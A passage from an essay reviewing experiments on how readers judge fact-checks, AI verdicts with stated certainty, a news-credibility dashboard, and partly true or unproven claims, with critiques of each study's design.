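Adding more outlets to a fact-check may do little to reduce belief in a rumour if readers don't notice them. In one experiment in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, 500 people read fact-checks of false rumours with the logos of one, four or seven newsrooms. Belief in the rumours fell by 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68 points respectively, with no significant difference between the groups. But people who had seen one logo estimated an average of 2.8, and people who had seen four estimated 3.0. The result may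 therefore reflect how readers respond to rows of logos more than how they respond to knowing that several newsrooms agree.

### Evidence without a source

Readers can also ignore an outlet's reputation and judge the evidence itself. In the 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants relied on the documents more often than on the AI's verdict, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside pages, people clicked on sources in only 10% to 28% of cases. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same page as the verdict, which probably explains much of the difference.

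Some readers relied on a written explanation instead of checking all the evidence. Among people who received only a verdict and a certainty figure, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also received an explanation. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use the evidence less (correlation −0.29), so those most likely to accept a wrong verdict may be the least likely to discover the mistake.

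Participants saw documents without source names and were asked to treat them all as reasonably reliable. Their heavy use of the evidence therefore shows what people do when someone else has vouched for it. Only written comments suggest that some participants took statistics as a mark of a respectable source. To measure how much numbers add to credibility, researchers would have to show the same document with and without them.

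The experiment did measure how one number, the AI's stated certainty, affected whether participants accepted its verdicts. They accepted 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. By design, half the verdicts at each level were wrong, so stated certainty did not indicate whether a verdict was right. Paying attention to certainty is reasonable if a system's figures are accurate, but participants had no way to tell that these figures were inaccurate.

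### A dashboard of signals

Khatiwada, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence*, tested several signals at once. In 2023, 100 people, nearly all under 35, read six news articles in a laboratory. Half of them had a browser dashboard that showed the outlet's political leaning and the emotional tone of the article. On false articles, it also displayed warnings and highlighted suspicious wording. The table gives the average credibility ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with the control group's figure for true articles worked out from its other averages:

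| Articles | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.19 | 3.16 |
| False | 2.95 | 2.68 |

People with the dashboard rated false articles lower and true ones about the same. They were also more inclined to cross-check the false articles. But the warnings appeared only on articles the researchers had classified as false, so a reader could do well by distrusting anything with a warning. A real system would sometimes put warnings on true articles.

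The classification of articles as true or false is also doubtful. One "false" article was a correct CBS News report that a substance found in the White House had been confirmed to be cocaine, and one "true" article was satire from the *Free Beacon*. Lower trust in the CBS report therefore counts as better judgment in the table, and with only three articles of each kind, a single mistake like this matters.

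The dashboard probably made little difference to people's confidence in their ability to evaluate news, although Khatiwada and colleagues also report that it increased this confidence. Averaged over four questions, confidence rose by 0.21 points with the dashboard and 0.20 points without it. It rose significantly on three of the four questions in the dashboard group and on none in the control group.

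The study provides little evidence about source reputation in particular. The dashboard's outlet ratings came from AllSides, a company that rates political leaning, and participants saw them together with its other features. In interviews with 28 dashboard users, the pop-up warnings came up 18 times and the information about sources 10 times. Five of the 28 worried that the tool had made them more sceptical of all news, which would be a poor result for readers who mostly see accurate reports.

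### Partly true and unproven claims

Almost all of these experiments sort claims into true and false, even claims that don't fit either category. Warren and colleagues, for example, used the claim that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" without producing as much energy as it took to build. Their AI system labelled this false with 31% certainty. According to the evidence, a windmill on a good site can produce that much energy within three years, but one on a bad site may never do so. Participants could not answer that the claim was true only of badly placed windmills.

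The 120 headlines that Dias and colleagues checked included 34 with some falsehood and 21 that they could not settle, but the paper doesn't report how naming the outlet affected belief in each group. Every headline in the ChatGPT experiment was either true or false, so its "unsure" verdicts show how readers respond when a system can't determine the answer, not how they respond to claims that nobody can yet settle.

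An experiment described in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) comes closer, because its AI labels included intermediate grades. Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and the labels included "inaccurate", "unverified", "somewhat accurate" and "accurate". The researchers treated these labels as steps on a single scale, with "unverified" just above "inaccurate", which repeats the mistake of treating missing evidence as a degree of falsehood.

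A single rating can't show whether readers have understood a partly true claim. Someone who gives the post about vaccines and excess deaths a 5 out of 10 may accept that deaths rose but reject vaccines as the cause, or may be unsure about both. An experiment would have to ask about each part of the claim separately to tell these readers apart.
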